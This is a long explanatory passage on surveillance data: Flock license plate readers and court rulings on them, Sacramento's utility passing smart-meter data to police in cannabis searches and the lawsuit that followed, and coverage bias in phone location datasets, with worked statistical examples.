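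An officer who abuses the system is unlikely to record the real reason for a search. In August 2026 police in Florida arrested an officer accused of making more than 700 unauthorised searches for his estranged wife's car over almost two years. *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, from the campaign site HaveIBeenFlocked, estimates that a Virginia town reviewing nationwide searches by hand would have to check about 150,000 a week. At ten seconds each, that is full-time work for ten people.

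### Claims about crimes solved

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Gioino that the company helps solve crimes every day that would otherwise go unsolved, including murders and cases of missing children. In the Brown University case, for example, police used the cameras to get from a vague description to a plate number within days. But the description came from a witness, and nobody can know how long police would have needed without the cameras.

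Supporters of license plate readers cite studies suggesting that the cameras reduce car theft, according to *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026). For other crimes, the article links to a list of seven solved cases on Police1, a police trade site. Such a list cannot show how many crimes the network solves overall, because it omits searches that led nowhere and does not identify cases that detectives would have solved anyway. A fair test would compare the share of crimes solved in towns with and without cameras, before and after installation, and count wrongful stops as well as arrests.

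The evidence for license plate readers is probably strongest for car theft, since the stolen car carries the plate and a hotlist match is direct evidence. This does not support keeping every driver's movements, because a system could check each plate against the list and immediately delete those that did not match. The Brown search needed the stored history, so a city that chose instant deletion would give up some leads of that kind.

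### Cancelled contracts and state laws

Gioino counted 82 terminated Flock contracts since 2021 and acts of vandalism against the cameras in 36 states. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Flagstaff, Arizona, considered tighter safeguards, but its mayor concluded that residents had lost trust in the company, and the council ended the contract. In California, the El Cerrito council voted 3–2 in May 2026 not to renew, which the ACLU says will save the city $315,000 over three years. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public interest law firm, lists several more places that acted in October 2026. Cumberland, Rhode Island, voted 6–1 to end its contract after a lawsuit over a false arrest, and the sheriff's department in Custer County, Colorado, cited privacy and police use of the databases.

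Few communities have cancelled their license plate reader programs, compared with the more than 5,000 that use the readers. A town that removes its cameras protects drivers on its own streets, but its residents still pass readers when they drive to the next town.

Watford reported for the news service Stateline that more than a dozen states have laws governing police technologies such as plate readers, facial recognition and drones, but that the country has no consistent framework. Several laws limit sharing, but the network's design makes these limits easy to break. California forbids cities to share plate data outside the state, yet Santa Cruz officials discovered that records from the city's eight cameras had gone to Flock's national network without their knowledge. In Virginia, agencies continued to share data with 800 out-of-state agencies, apparently in breach of a new state law. Some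 counties in California and Illinois looked up plates for Customs and Border Protection (CBP), although both states ban sharing with federal immigration authorities. A local officer can run a search for a federal agent and pass on the result without formally transferring the database.

### Whether plate tracking is a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and generally requires police to get a judge's warrant first. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* relies on *United States v. Knotts*, a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court held that anyone watching can see a car's movements on public roads. Opponents argue that no bystander could watch a car for a month across several states.

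In June 2026 a majority of the Supreme Court found in *Chatrie*, a case about phones, that the Fourth Amendment limits police searches of past phone locations held by technology companies. Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* that Judge Sara Hill, in Oklahoma, relied on the decision on 1 October when she threw out plate evidence in a drug case. A deputy had looked up Melisa Kyle's car for no apparent reason except its California plate, and received a month of records with more than 50 sightings in several states. Hill described such searches as "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice".

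Other courts disagree. In November, Alabama judge Bill Lewis refused to exclude plate evidence against a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Lewis reasoned that a plate reader captures a car at only one moment, and that courts must rule on the network as it is, not on what it might become. *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants* (Frank, 2026) reported that an Ohio court also ruled that police need no warrant. Flock said that Hill's ruling went against the weight of authority and that it expected a higher court to overturn it. None of these decisions binds the whole country. A challenge to the cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, had reached a federal appeals court by July, according to *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (WV MetroNews, 2026).

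The judges differ mainly over when separate snapshots amount to tracking. Kyle's 50 sightings averaged fewer than two a day. The driver on the road with six cameras would produce five times as many. If courts decide by counting sightings, drivers in the most heavily watched places will therefore have the strongest claims, and rural drivers may have none. Requiring a warrant for every search of stored records would avoid this difference, but it would also slow police in urgent cases unless those cases were exempt.

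Schott won his lawsuit on narrower grounds. On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable, his lawyers at the Institute for Justice announced in *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026). According to Putman's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (2026), the verdict rested on evidence that Schott had not committed the alleged traffic offence and that a county policy or custom led to the stop. The verdict gives drivers a remedy against invented offences, but it does not help someone like Gutierrez Lugo, whom police stopped for driving five miles an hour over the limit.

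### Who owns the images

Flock says that its customers own the data and that it typically deletes records after 30 days. But the Los Angeles police department's inspector general found at least one contract that allowed Flock to keep data for five years and use it for any purpose it chose, Gioino reported. In February 2026 Flock changed its standard terms to give itself a perpetual licence to use "anonymized" data even after a contract ends, according to Fuck Flock's *The Legal Landscape*, which cites the ACLU's reading. Travel records may not be anonymous even without plate numbers, since a few times and places can single out one driver.

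Flock has also trained its AI on camera footage, according to other 404 Media reports, reposted on Poliverso, about an exposed online panel. A city can require Flock to delete its images after 30 days, but deletion does not undo any training already done on them. A council that wants to prevent this has to forbid training in the contract, before the cameras start recording. Drivers are not a party to that contract, and owning a car gives them no say over pictures of it.

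## Smart electricity meters and police in Sacramento

License plate readers record drivers only where someone has installed a camera, but almost every home has an electricity meter. An older analogue meter shows a running total, which a worker reads every month or quarter. A smart meter measures a home's electricity use over short intervals, often 15 minutes or an hour, and sends the readings to the utility by radio.

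The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned utility in California, first rolled out smart meters between 2009 and 2011. According to SMUD's *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025), a court brief, it now has about 750,000 of them. Each meter transmits hourly consumption readings every four hours. Together they produce 18 million readings a day, none labelled with what was switched on. For about a decade, SMUD also searched its customers' consumption data on behalf of police looking for illegal cannabis farms.

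### Clustering homes by daily load curve

A home's load curve shows how its electricity use changes over the day. With hourly readings, each day is a list of 24 numbers. Analysts usually average similar days, such as winter weekdays, then cluster the averages, often with k-means.

The analyst first has to decide whether the size of a home's consumption should count or only its shape. Take three invented homes, with the day cut into four blocks to keep the sums short:

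| Home | Night | Morning | Afternoon | Evening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 kWh | 2 kWh | 2 kWh | 6 kWh | 12 kWh |
| B | 10 kWh | 10 kWh | 10 kWh | 30 kWh | 60 kWh |
| C | 2 kWh | 2 kWh | 6 kWh | 2 kWh | 12 kWh |

The squared distance is 32 between A and C and 768 between A and B, so k-means would group A and C, the two small homes. If the analyst first divides each reading by the home's daily total, A and B have identical curves and C's is different.

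The shape of a home's daily electricity use matters most for setting tariffs. SMUD's default rates for homes depend on the time of day, and a utility that knows how many homes peak in the evening can estimate how much demand a higher evening price might shift and whose bills it would raise. For planning the grid, the size of the load matters more. If ten homes on one street each charge a car at 7 kilowatts (kW) at the same time, the local transformer has to supply 70 kW on top of its other load.

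Newer methods often turn each electricity-use curve into an embedding before clustering. The model-based method of Park, Kim and colleagues could instead give a household, for example, a 70% chance of belonging to one group and a 30% chance of belonging to another, which suits households whose electricity use differs greatly between weekdays and weekends.

Any of these methods can hide a person whose consumption has an unusual cause. Someone who needs constant heating for medical reasons may share a cluster with people who simply like a warm house. A tariff designed on the assumption that everyone in the cluster can turn the heating down will penalise the person who needs constant heating for their illness.

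### What hourly readings reveal

Shorter intervals between meter readings make it easier to identify individual appliances. A 3 kW kettle that boils for three minutes produces an obvious spike in readings taken every few seconds, but it adds only 0.15 kWh to an hourly reading, which could equally come from a lamp or a television. An electric car charging at 7 kW for four hours would stand out in both.

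The two sides in the Sacramento case disagreed about how much hourly data can show. EFF, whose lawyers brought the case, argues that detailed usage data can reveal when people sleep, shower or leave the house. SMUD replied that hourly totals raise no privacy concern. It criticized the other side's expert, Stephen Wicker, because his draft report said the privacy risk starts at 30-minute intervals, while the final version, completed after lawyers had reviewed the draft, said one hour. SMUD also said Wicker had conceded that hourly data could at most confirm whether somebody was at home.

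Even that concession matters, because a burglar or a violent former partner would want to know this. SMUD's position is also hard to reconcile with the fact that its analysts told police which homes appeared to be growing cannabis, using hourly patterns for some requests. SMUD answered that its staff could only guess at the reasons for a pattern without seeing the equipment. That is a fair description of the evidence, and it is a good reason not to send such guesses to police in bulk.

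### Requests for whole zip codes

Indoor cannabis growers typically keep their lamps on for 18 hours a day while the plants grow and 12 hours while they flower. A house full of lamps therefore uses a lot of electricity, and its load curve has a long, flat top. Since 2016, Californian adults have been allowed to grow up to six plants at home. In 2017 the city of Sacramento introduced a $500 penalty for each plant above six, so a house with 106 plants could cost its owner $50,000.

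To find growers, police emailed SMUD a form that named one or more zip codes and usually a level of monthly consumption. SMUD's analysts searched the database and sent back customers' names, addresses and usage. The analysts worked in a unit that normally detected electricity theft, which can also cause unusual usage patterns.

EFF's *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025) summarises the correspondence and lists each of these requests. The city accepted the summary, but SMUD did not. Together with figures from EFF, it shows how the threshold fell.

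| Date | Monthly consumption that police asked for |
|---|---|
| November 2014 | 7,000 kWh (the form said "7 Kwh") |
| 2015–2016 | 5,000 kWh |
| 2017 | 4,000 kWh in some requests, 5,000 kWh in others |
| 2023 | 2,800 kWh |

A home that uses 2,800 kWh in a month draws an average of 3.9 kW. That is high, but heating, air conditioning or the size of the home can explain it, as SMUD analysts acknowledged. One analyst admitted using 3,500 kWh in the previous month. In later requests, police asked for customers who used at least 2,800 kWh and also showed a 12- or 18-hour pattern.

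SMUD's staff had some say in the usage threshold. In May 2016 a Sacramento officer asked for homes above 5,000 kWh but told the analyst that a lower figure would be fine if it could "still almost guarantee a grow". The analyst returned lists of 222 addresses, all labelled "growing", with many others crossed out. Nobody had looked inside these homes, so the label, like the cluster name "retired couples", made an inference look like a fact. On another occasion, according to EFF's *First Amended Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Complaint*, an analyst warned police that some of the high users on a list might not be growing anything.

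EFF counts more than 33,000 tips in total, though the same address could appear in several of them. SMUD's analysts listed 403 addresses in zip code 95828 in April 2018 and 369 there a month later.

Police asked about some areas far more than others. Zip code 95824 appears in at least ten of the requests and lists between December 2014 and April 2018. Practically every home had a meter, so the inequality came from the choice of which records to search. Two households that used the same amount of electricity could face very different risks of a police visit because they lived in different zip codes.

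### A hand-set rule, not a learned one

The police filter was a rule that people wrote by hand and applied to unlabelled data. It was based on an officer's or analyst's idea of what a grower looks like, and no algorithm had learned it from the readings. The rule was in some ways cruder than a clustering method, but it could be easier to challenge because a judge can ask why the threshold was 2,800 kWh, while a cluster's boundary depends on every other home in the data.

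Clustering would probably have been a poor way to find growers. Suppose there were 650 of them among hundreds of thousands of homes. In the formula for the error added by merging two groups, the size factor is about 643 for merging the growers with a cluster of 60,000 ordinary homes, and 30,000 for merging two ordinary groups of 60,000. K-means would therefore merge the growers with ordinary homes unless their curves were almost seven times as far from their neighbours' as the two ordinary groups' curves were from each other. A developer could ask for hundreds of clusters, but would then have to decide which of them looked like cannabis, so a hand-set rule would still be needed at that later stage.

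An anomaly detector would have found homes with unusual electricity use more easily, but it would not have distinguished a cannabis grower from a cryptocurrency miner. According to the petition, SMUD's lists had included cryptocurrency miners and an elderly woman who kept her lights on at all hours because she was worried about safety.

None of these approaches supplies the missing labels. To measure how often a filter is right, someone has to visit a random sample of flagged homes and some unflagged ones, and record what they find. If police visit only the homes that look most suspicious, they will overestimate the filter's accuracy.

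### Why most flags can be wrong

As with smugglers on the roads, even a fairly accurate filter can flag mostly innocent people if growers are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 650 of 650,000 homes have illegal growers, and that a filter flags 90% of those homes and 0.5% of the others.

| | Growers | Other homes | All homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 650 | 649,350 | 650,000 |
| Flagged | 585 | about 3,247 | about 3,832 |

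Only 585 of the 3,832 flags, or about 15%, are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag at most about 0.09% of innocent homes, less than a fifth of the original error rate.

Police could make the filter's flags more accurate by searching only where growers are common. If all 650 growers lived in an area with 65,000 homes, the same filter would wrongly flag about 322 homes there, and 65% of its flags would be right. This is the best case for choosing particular zip codes, but police would need to know independently where the growers live. In 2017 the city's cannabis chief estimated that people were growing cannabis illegally in 1,000 Sacramento homes. The petition alleges that this figure came from SMUD's data, in which case it could not be used to check SMUD's lists.

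Before applying for warrants to search addresses on a list, officers sent letters to some, drove past others and checked number plates. These steps would have cleared many innocent people, though some would first have received an accusing letter or a visit.

Alfonso Nguyen, a college counsellor who lives with his elderly mother in Sacramento County, describes such a visit in a sworn statement, *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen in Support of Petition for Writ of Mandate* (Nguyen, 2025). A spinal cord injury prevents his body from regulating its temperature properly, so he runs heat pumps or air conditioning almost constantly. He also charges an electric wheelchair at home. In May 2020, he says, two sheriff's deputies came to his gate, told him that SMUD had reported high electricity use, and accused him of growing marijuana. When he refused to let them in without a warrant, one put a hand over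 his holstered gun, called him a liar and threatened to come back and arrest him.

SMUD first denied having disclosed Nguyen's data, then admitted it a few days later. According to Nguyen, deputies without a warrant had pushed past him a few years earlier, searched the house and found nothing. In the petition, the lawyers say they believe SMUD's data led to that visit too, but they don't state it as fact.

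His electricity use was high for a medical reason and probably stable from year to year, so a detector that compared each home with its own past would probably not have flagged him. The monthly threshold compared him with everyone else, so his disability put him at greater risk of being flagged.

### Asian households

The lawsuit also alleged that the scheme targeted Asian residents. SMUD pointed out that even Wicker conceded that smart meter data cannot reveal race. But the lists the filter produced included names, from which an analyst or officer could infer ethnicity, rightly or wrongly.

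| Evidence or allegation | SMUD's reply |
|---|---|
| In a 2017 email, an analyst called a suspected house "Asian" and noted "multiple Asians" at another address. | The analyst was corroborating a tip that had described the suspects as Asian. |
| An analyst sent police a text message that described customers as Asian. | The message may not be genuine, and the analyst did not remember sending it. |
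| In 2018 an officer removed non-Asian names from a SMUD list and asked for more information about the rest. | Nothing shows why names were missing, and SMUD has no control over how police narrow their lists. |
| An analyst left out homes in a mainly white neighbourhood. | Thousands of pages of documents and hours of testimony contain no evidence of institutional bias. |

The email is the best-supported piece of evidence, since SMUD quotes it in its own brief and disputes only its meaning. The petition also alleges that the city translated its warning letters only into Chinese, and that 86% of the penalties in the two years before September 2019 went to owners with recognisably Asian names. The penalties totalled nearly $100 million.

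The 86% figure alone does not show where the disparity arose. The city fined property owners even where a tenant had grown the cannabis, so the right comparison is with the owners of all homes used for illegal growing. Nobody has an independent count of those owners. An audit could instead examine each step, from the choice of zip codes to the list, the investigation and the fine. If the Asian share rose sharply between the list and the investigation, for instance, the cause would lie in how police picked names from the list. Leaving names off the lists until officers had a separate reason to suspect an address would have prevented police from choosing whom to investigate by name.

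The judge ruled on the petition's two legal claims, one about unreasonable searches and one about the confidentiality of electricity data, but did not decide whether the scheme was discriminatory.

### SMUD's and the city's arguments

California protects electricity customers' data differently depending on their supplier. Police need a warrant or a judicially approved subpoena to obtain data from private companies such as PG&E. Section 8381 of the Public Utilities Code forbids public utilities to share a customer's consumption data unless another law requires it. One such law, section 7927.410 of the Government Code, requires disclosure when a police agency makes a request "relative to an ongoing investigation".

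SMUD's main defence was that this left it no choice. It told the Sacramento Bee, in a statement quoted by Reason, that it had to provide usage data on request and in accordance with police's "specific investigation". In court it made several further arguments:

- SMUD is not a police agency and does not carry out searches.
- Customers had consented through a privacy policy, which SMUD links to on its bills and updates every year.
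- The usage data belong to SMUD, which has a constitutional right to share information with the government.
- Anyone who objected could ask for an analogue meter.
- SMUD had received only five zip code requests in 2024 and none so far in 2025, so there was little left to stop.

The argument that residents consented is weak. They have no practical alternative to SMUD for electricity, and roughly 40% of them became customers before the privacy policy mentioned this kind of disclosure. Few people would expect a link on the back of an electricity bill to authorise a search for criminals.

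The City of Sacramento (2025) opposed the petition separately. It cited, among other decisions, *ACLU Foundation v. Superior Court*, a 2017 case in which police had tried to keep license plate scans secret by claiming they were records of investigations. The California Supreme Court had held that mass scanning is not an investigation, because it does not target any particular crime. The central question about SMUD's lists was also whether they were part of an investigation of a particular crime.

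### The ruling

Judge Shelleyanne Chang heard the case in October 2025 and ruled on 20 November that SMUD had violated section 8381. Police had made their requests at regular intervals, on a form SMUD had drafted with the words about an ongoing investigation pre-printed, and SMUD knew there was no investigation beyond the city's general interest in enforcing its cannabis laws. At the hearing she had called the practice "a dragnet for all the users within a particular zip code", according to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026). She did not accept SMUD's arguments about consent, ownership or free speech.

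In its *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), dated 8 January, Sacramento County Superior Court denied the other claim, that the scheme breached the ban on unreasonable searches in California's constitution. SMUD had relied on *People v. Stanley*, a 1999 decision that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the total amount of electricity delivered to them. EFF objected that the court's reasoning missed the main problem, which was that SMUD searched detailed hourly data at the request of police and passed on its conclusions.

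The disagreement therefore depends on which data are considered. A monthly total resembles what a meter reader has always seen, but an analogue meter could not show a 12- or 18-hour pattern of use. In 2018 a federal appeals court held in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* that a city utility's collection of 15-minute readings was a search, though a reasonable one, partly because the city was not collecting them to prosecute anyone. SMUD argued that the case did not help the residents because its own readings were hourly. However, the Naperville judges had not been asked to approve police use of the data.

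The judge also rejected both claims against the city and its police chief. She found that the Asian American Liberation Network, a community group that had joined the suit, lacked standing. The parties who benefit from her order are therefore Nguyen and the other resident, Khurshid Khoja, although in practice it protects every SMUD customer.

Sacramento County Superior Court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) ordered the Sacramento Municipal Utility District to stop giving police customer information by zip code without an ongoing investigation, and to report within 60 days on what it had done to comply. Police may still ask about a particular customer whom they are investigating, and the order does not require police to delete the lists they already hold. It also does not bind other utilities, because a trial court's decision sets no precedent in California. The Electronic Frontier Foundation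 says public utilities across the state should still take it as a warning.

Enforcing the statute took more than four years, seven depositions and nearly 100,000 pages of documents. In March 2026 the residents' lawyers asked the court to make SMUD pay about $2.09 million in fees. A customer in Nguyen's position could hardly have brought the case without a free legal team.

### Opting out and load hiding

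SMUD customers can choose an analogue meter instead of a smart one for a fee of about $145 plus $14 a month, or about $313 in the first year. Around 700 SMUD meters, fewer than one in 1,000, are analogue. An analogue meter would hide a home's daily routine from SMUD, but a worker would still read the total every three months. If Nguyen had switched, SMUD would still have seen his high average monthly consumption.

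Load hiding, a technical alternative, uses a battery between the meter and the home's appliances. The battery charges when the household uses little electricity and discharges when it uses a lot, so the meter records a flatter curve. How much this hides depends on the battery's size. A hypothetical home might use 0.3 kW when everyone is out or asleep and 1.5 kW during the eight hours when people are home and awake, for an average of 0.7 kW. A battery that can deliver 0.8 kW for those eight hours (6.4 kWh) would make the curve completely flat, so it would no longer show when anyone is at home.

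A cannabis grower would need a much larger battery. Lamps that draw 7 kW for 12 hours use 84 kWh a day, and spreading this evenly over 24 hours takes 42 kWh of storage, more than six times what the ordinary household needs. Concealing a bedtime is therefore cheaper than concealing a cannabis farm, which weakens the objection that load hiding mainly helps criminals.

In either case a battery shifts consumption without reducing it. If the grower's battery returns 90% of the energy it stores, it wastes almost 5 kWh a day and adds about 140 kWh to the monthly total. It could hide the home from a search for 12-hour patterns but would make the home slightly easier to find with a threshold of 2,800 kWh. It also cannot hide a two-week holiday, because total consumption drops. A battery would have almost nothing to smooth for someone like Nguyen, whose consumption is high around the clock.

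## Phone location data and the people it misses

A phone goes almost everywhere its owner goes. Companies collect phone locations through ordinary apps, and researchers and officials use the data to plan transport, follow epidemics and measure segregation. The records contain positions and times, but no labels for who the person is or what they were doing.

### How apps and advertising auctions produce pings

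A location record, or ping, contains a device identifier, a time, a latitude and a longitude. The phone creates a ping when an app requests its location, so pings come at irregular intervals. *Amenity complexity and urban locations of socio-economic mixing* (2022) explains this for records from 5.2 million devices in Hungary. A navigation app may request the location every few seconds during a drive, while a weather app may do so only when the user opens it. Data companies combine pings from many apps.

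Advertising auctions are another source of location data. When an app offers advertising space in an automatic auction, its advertising software sends potential buyers a description that may include the phone's location and its advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Bidders receive this description even if they lose. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the data broker Mobilewalla of collecting precise locations from such auctions even when it placed no advert, according to a statement by Khan, Bedoya and Slaughter, three of its commissioners at the time.

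Suppliers usually say the people in their data opted in, because each person allowed at least one app to use their location. Someone may have done this only to get a weather forecast, so the later collection is passive, as when a platform trains a model on photographs posted for friends. According to the FTC's *Mobilewalla Complaint*, people generally have no dealings with Mobilewalla and mostly don't know it has their data.

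### Turning pings into stops, homes and routines

Raw location pings jump about even when a phone is still. Analysts therefore use stop detection, which reduces the pings to a list of places where the person stayed. *Infostop* (Aslak and Alessandretti, 2020) describes one such algorithm.

Infostop first identifies stays, which are runs of pings in which the phone remains within a set distance for at least a set time, without too long a gap between pings. With a distance of 20 metres and a minimum of ten minutes, a phone that sends regular pings from a café between 12:10 and 12:45 has one stay there. Pings outside any stay count as travel.

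The algorithm then groups stays that belong to the same destination, because measurement errors can make two visits to the same café appear 15 metres apart. It treats every stay as a point in a network and links two points if they lie within a second preset distance of each other. It then searches the network for communities, which are sets of points with many links among themselves and few to the rest, and treats each community as one destination. The analyst does not have to specify how many destinations there are.

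Many researchers use DBSCAN, which also groups pictures in pedestrian matching, for this last step. DBSCAN follows chains of neighbouring points, so it tends to merge adjacent buildings if the readings from them overlap. Aslak and Alessandretti compared Infostop with DBSCAN on data from about 1,000 students at the Technical University of Denmark. As they added students, Infostop's largest destination levelled off at about 100 metres across, whereas DBSCAN's kept growing.

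Shared destinations also reveal relationships. The more often the algorithm placed two students at the same off-campus destination at the same time, the more they called and texted each other.

Analysts usually guess that a person lives where their phone spends most nights. The place where it spends most weekdays is probably their school or workplace, and several weeks of these locations show their routine. The guess about home is wrong for people who work at night. A night nurse, for example, appears to live at the hospital.

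The Danish phones reported a position every one or two minutes, far more often than many commercial records do. Suppose two patients each spend 50 minutes at a clinic. One phone sends a ping every five minutes, and the algorithm records a stay. The other sends one ping on arrival and its next from home, so the algorithm finds no stay at the clinic. *Enhancing stop location detection for incomplete urban mobility datasets* (2024) describes the same problem with gaps in density-based methods such as DBSCAN. Counting a phone's pings doesn't fully solve the problem, because their spacing matters too. *Garden city* (2024) compared two simulated versions of one journey, with the same expected number of pings but different spacing within each burst, and concluded that overall frequency may be a poor guide for setting up stop detection.

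The longest gap allowed between pings also affects the result. Suppose a phone sends a ping from home at 22:00 and another from the same place at 07:00. If the analyst allows gaps of up to 24 hours, the algorithm finds a nine-hour stay, even if the owner worked a night shift elsewhere in between. If the analyst allows only one hour, the algorithm finds no stay and may not detect a home for the owner.

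### Embeddings of places from 25.4 million devices

In *Beyond Distance*, Weng, Kim and colleagues (2025) used people's stops in 11 large US metropolitan areas to learn how their movements connect neighbourhoods. They defined neighbourhoods as census block groups, which typically have between 600 and 3,000 residents. They adapted Word2Vec, a method that learns embeddings of words by predicting which words appear near each other in sentences, by treating each neighbourhood as a word and the sequence of neighbourhoods one person visited as a sentence.

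Two neighbourhoods get similar embeddings if people tend to visit them in similar sequences, even if few travel directly from one to the other. In Boston, after adjusting for the neighbourhoods' size, the distance between embeddings explained 61% of the variation in movement between neighbourhoods, while distance on the map explained 33%.

The team then looked for pairs of neighbourhoods that were close on the map but far apart in the embeddings. They sorted pairs within 20 kilometres of each other into one-kilometre bands and labelled as "barriers" the 5% in each band whose embedding distance most exceeded the expected value. County borders, differences in shops and services, and segregation by income and race predicted these barriers better than motorways or rivers did. A transport planner could use a map of the barriers to find places that a new bus route might connect.

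The sample may contain fewer than 25.4 million different phones. That total is the sum of the devices recorded in three winters, with 10.6 million in the first, 7.6 million in the second and 7.2 million in the third, so a phone present in all three may have been counted three times.

To check the sample, Weng and colleagues compared the number of devices in each block group with its population. The average rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean that block groups ranked in the same order by devices as by residents. This is reasonable evidence that the data follow where people live. It does not show which residents carry the phones or what share of residents the company recorded. A city where it recorded one resident in 20 could have as high a correlation as one where it recorded one in five.

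Coverage differed between cities. In the first winter the Dallas area had 1.33 million devices for 7.39 million people, or 18%, while the San Francisco area had 366,000 for 3.83 million, or under 10%.

The team also excluded anyone with fewer than five recorded stays in six months, and dropped any day with fewer than two stays or with more than an hour between one stay and the next. These rules prevent the model from learning false journeys, but they remove people whose phones rarely report a location. The map may then show a river as a barrier even if those people cross it by bus every day.

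### Voter rolls as a check on phone data

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, California's governor and several cities relied on visit counts from SafeGraph, a company with data on about 47 million US devices. SafeGraph had examined its own sample and judged it well balanced. But it had no information about the phones' owners, so it assumed they matched the average make-up of their home neighbourhoods and compared the totals only at national level.

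Coston, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, used voter records as an independent count of the people at some places. North Carolina's records show who voted in person on election day, with each voter's age and usually race. They matched 539,607 people who voted in November 2018 to 558 polling places, then compared the number of voters at each place with the number of phones.

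Polling places such as churches and community centres also have visitors who aren't voting, so the researchers took the number of phones on election day and subtracted the average for the day before and the day after. If a library had 8 phones on Monday, 30 on election day and 12 on Wednesday, voters would account for about 20 of the 30. If 1,000 people voted there, coverage would be 2%. The method gave negative counts for schools, so the researchers left schools out.

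The phone data captured a smaller share of voters at polling places where more of the voters were over 65 or non-white. The rank correlations were weak (−0.14 for age and −0.11 for race), so Coston and colleagues repeated the calculation for 40 other weekdays, when the voters' age and race should matter much less. The correlation was more negative on election day than on any of those days. The data captured about 3% of voters at the youngest and whitest polling places, and 0.7% at the oldest and least white. This gap of more than four to one matches the account in Stanford HAI's *Finding the COVID-19 Victims that Big Data Misses* (2021).

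To show what this could mean for policy, the researchers imagined an agency dividing masks between polling places according to phone counts.

| Type of polling place | Share of masks by phone count | Share by actual voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, whiter | 33% | 25% | +33% |
| Younger, less white | 33% | 35% | −5% |
| Older, whiter | 19% | 18% | +9% |
| Older, less white | 13% | 21% | −37% |

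The differences in the top and bottom rows are statistically significant. The places with the voters most at risk from the virus would have lost more than a third of their masks.

The audit covers one state on one day in 2018, so the size of the gap may be different today. It also compares places rather than people. Coverage may be low at a rural polling place because reception is poor, even if its older voters own as many phones as anyone else. Places with 20 extra phones had anywhere from 300 to 2,300 voters, so the data were noisy. An agency that allocates supplies by place still faces the shortfall in coverage, whatever its cause.

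### People with few pings

A person can be in a dataset and still contribute little data to it. Den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara (2025), in *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon*, counted how many data points each person supplied in the ten largest US cities in April 2019. In New York, a fifth of the people produced about 60% of the data. The city's Gini index, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, was 0.54 for data and 0.55 for income. In Philadelphia, data were more unequal than income, with Gini indexes of 0.60 and 0.53.

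The company supplied no details about individuals, so the researchers assigned each phone to a home census tract. They then trained a model for each city to predict the tract's typical number of data points from its residents' characteristics. Poverty and a high share of Black residents generally went with fewer points. A high share of Black residents lowered the prediction by up to 16.4% in Los Angeles but only 1.4% in San Jose. A high share of graduates lowered it by up to 7% in New York but raised it by up to 24.6% in San Antonio.

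den Nijs and colleagues also trained models on nine cities and tested them on the tenth. In half of the cases the model did considerably worse on the new city. A company that estimated its bias nationally and applied one correction everywhere could therefore make some cities' data worse.

Data cleaning often removes people with few data points entirely. The Hungarian researchers kept only devices with at least two destinations and more than four stays at each. If phones in poor neighbourhoods report their location less often, such a rule excludes their owners more often, even though income is not one of its criteria.

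The raw data in *Complete Trip* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contain 14.8 million devices for six Utah counties in 2020. The counties have about 2.6 million residents, so many of these devices must be visitors' phones or phones counted again under a new identifier. About 65% of the monthly device records cover a single day. An average month had 1.8 million devices, of which about 154,000 met the researchers' standard for regular activity, which required at least ten usable pings on each of seven days.

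### Two sources for one country

The company that supplies the data also affects who is missing. *One country, multiple portraits* (Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) compared Mexico's 2020 census in 2,478 municipalities with data from Facebook and Veraset. Facebook's owner, Meta, provides population counts to researchers, while Veraset combines location data from many apps.

| | Facebook | Veraset |
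|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10 to 100 times Veraset's | Much lower |
| Inequality of coverage between municipalities (Gini index) | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Coverage in a municipality with ten times the population | About 1.1 times as high | About 2.2 times as high |
| Main factors that predicted the gaps | Age and population structure | Internet access and wealth |

The figures in the third row follow from the growth rates Cabrera and colleagues estimated. A relief agency that used only the Veraset data after a hurricane would probably underestimate how many people lived in small, poor municipalities. Facebook's data would be safer for this, partly because so many Mexicans use Facebook. But Meta smooths its counts to protect privacy, and the counts cannot replace records of individual journeys.

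Neighbouring municipalities also tended to have similar coverage gaps, especially in the Veraset data. The researchers predicted a municipality's gap more accurately when their model included its neighbours' gaps. This could help in places without a recent census, but only if the neighbours' gaps have been measured.

### Missing hours

Even people with many pings are recorded more completely at some times than others. A runner may use a fitness app every morning but no location app in a café, so the data include the runs and miss the café visits. Phones may also restrict location services when the battery is low, which leaves gaps late in the day.

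*Correcting temporal bias in mobility data using time-use surveys* (Sanchez, Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) measured such gaps by comparing data from 1.8 million devices in 11 US cities with the American Time Use Survey, in which people report everything they did on one day. For each hour, income group and type of place, the researchers divided the time in the survey by the time in the phone data. If a group's restaurant time at noon was 1.5 times as long in the survey as in the phone data, they counted each minute of it in the phone data as 1.5 minutes.

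The researchers then recalculated how strongly income groups were segregated in restaurants, grocery shops and gyms, on a scale from 0 (all four groups spend equal time there) to 1 (only one group goes). The city averages changed by only 0.003 for restaurants, 0.008 for grocery shops and 0.02 for gyms. The scores for individual places could change much more. One Boston food outlet rose from 0.55 to 0.73 at noon, because the weights increased the time counted for an income group that was already prominent there.

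The phone data therefore seem good enough to compare cities but less reliable for a single café or a quiet hour. The survey is also limited, since only 2,502 of its respondents lived in the 11 cities. In quiet hours, a handful of people's answers determine the weights for thousands of phones.

### A reweighting example

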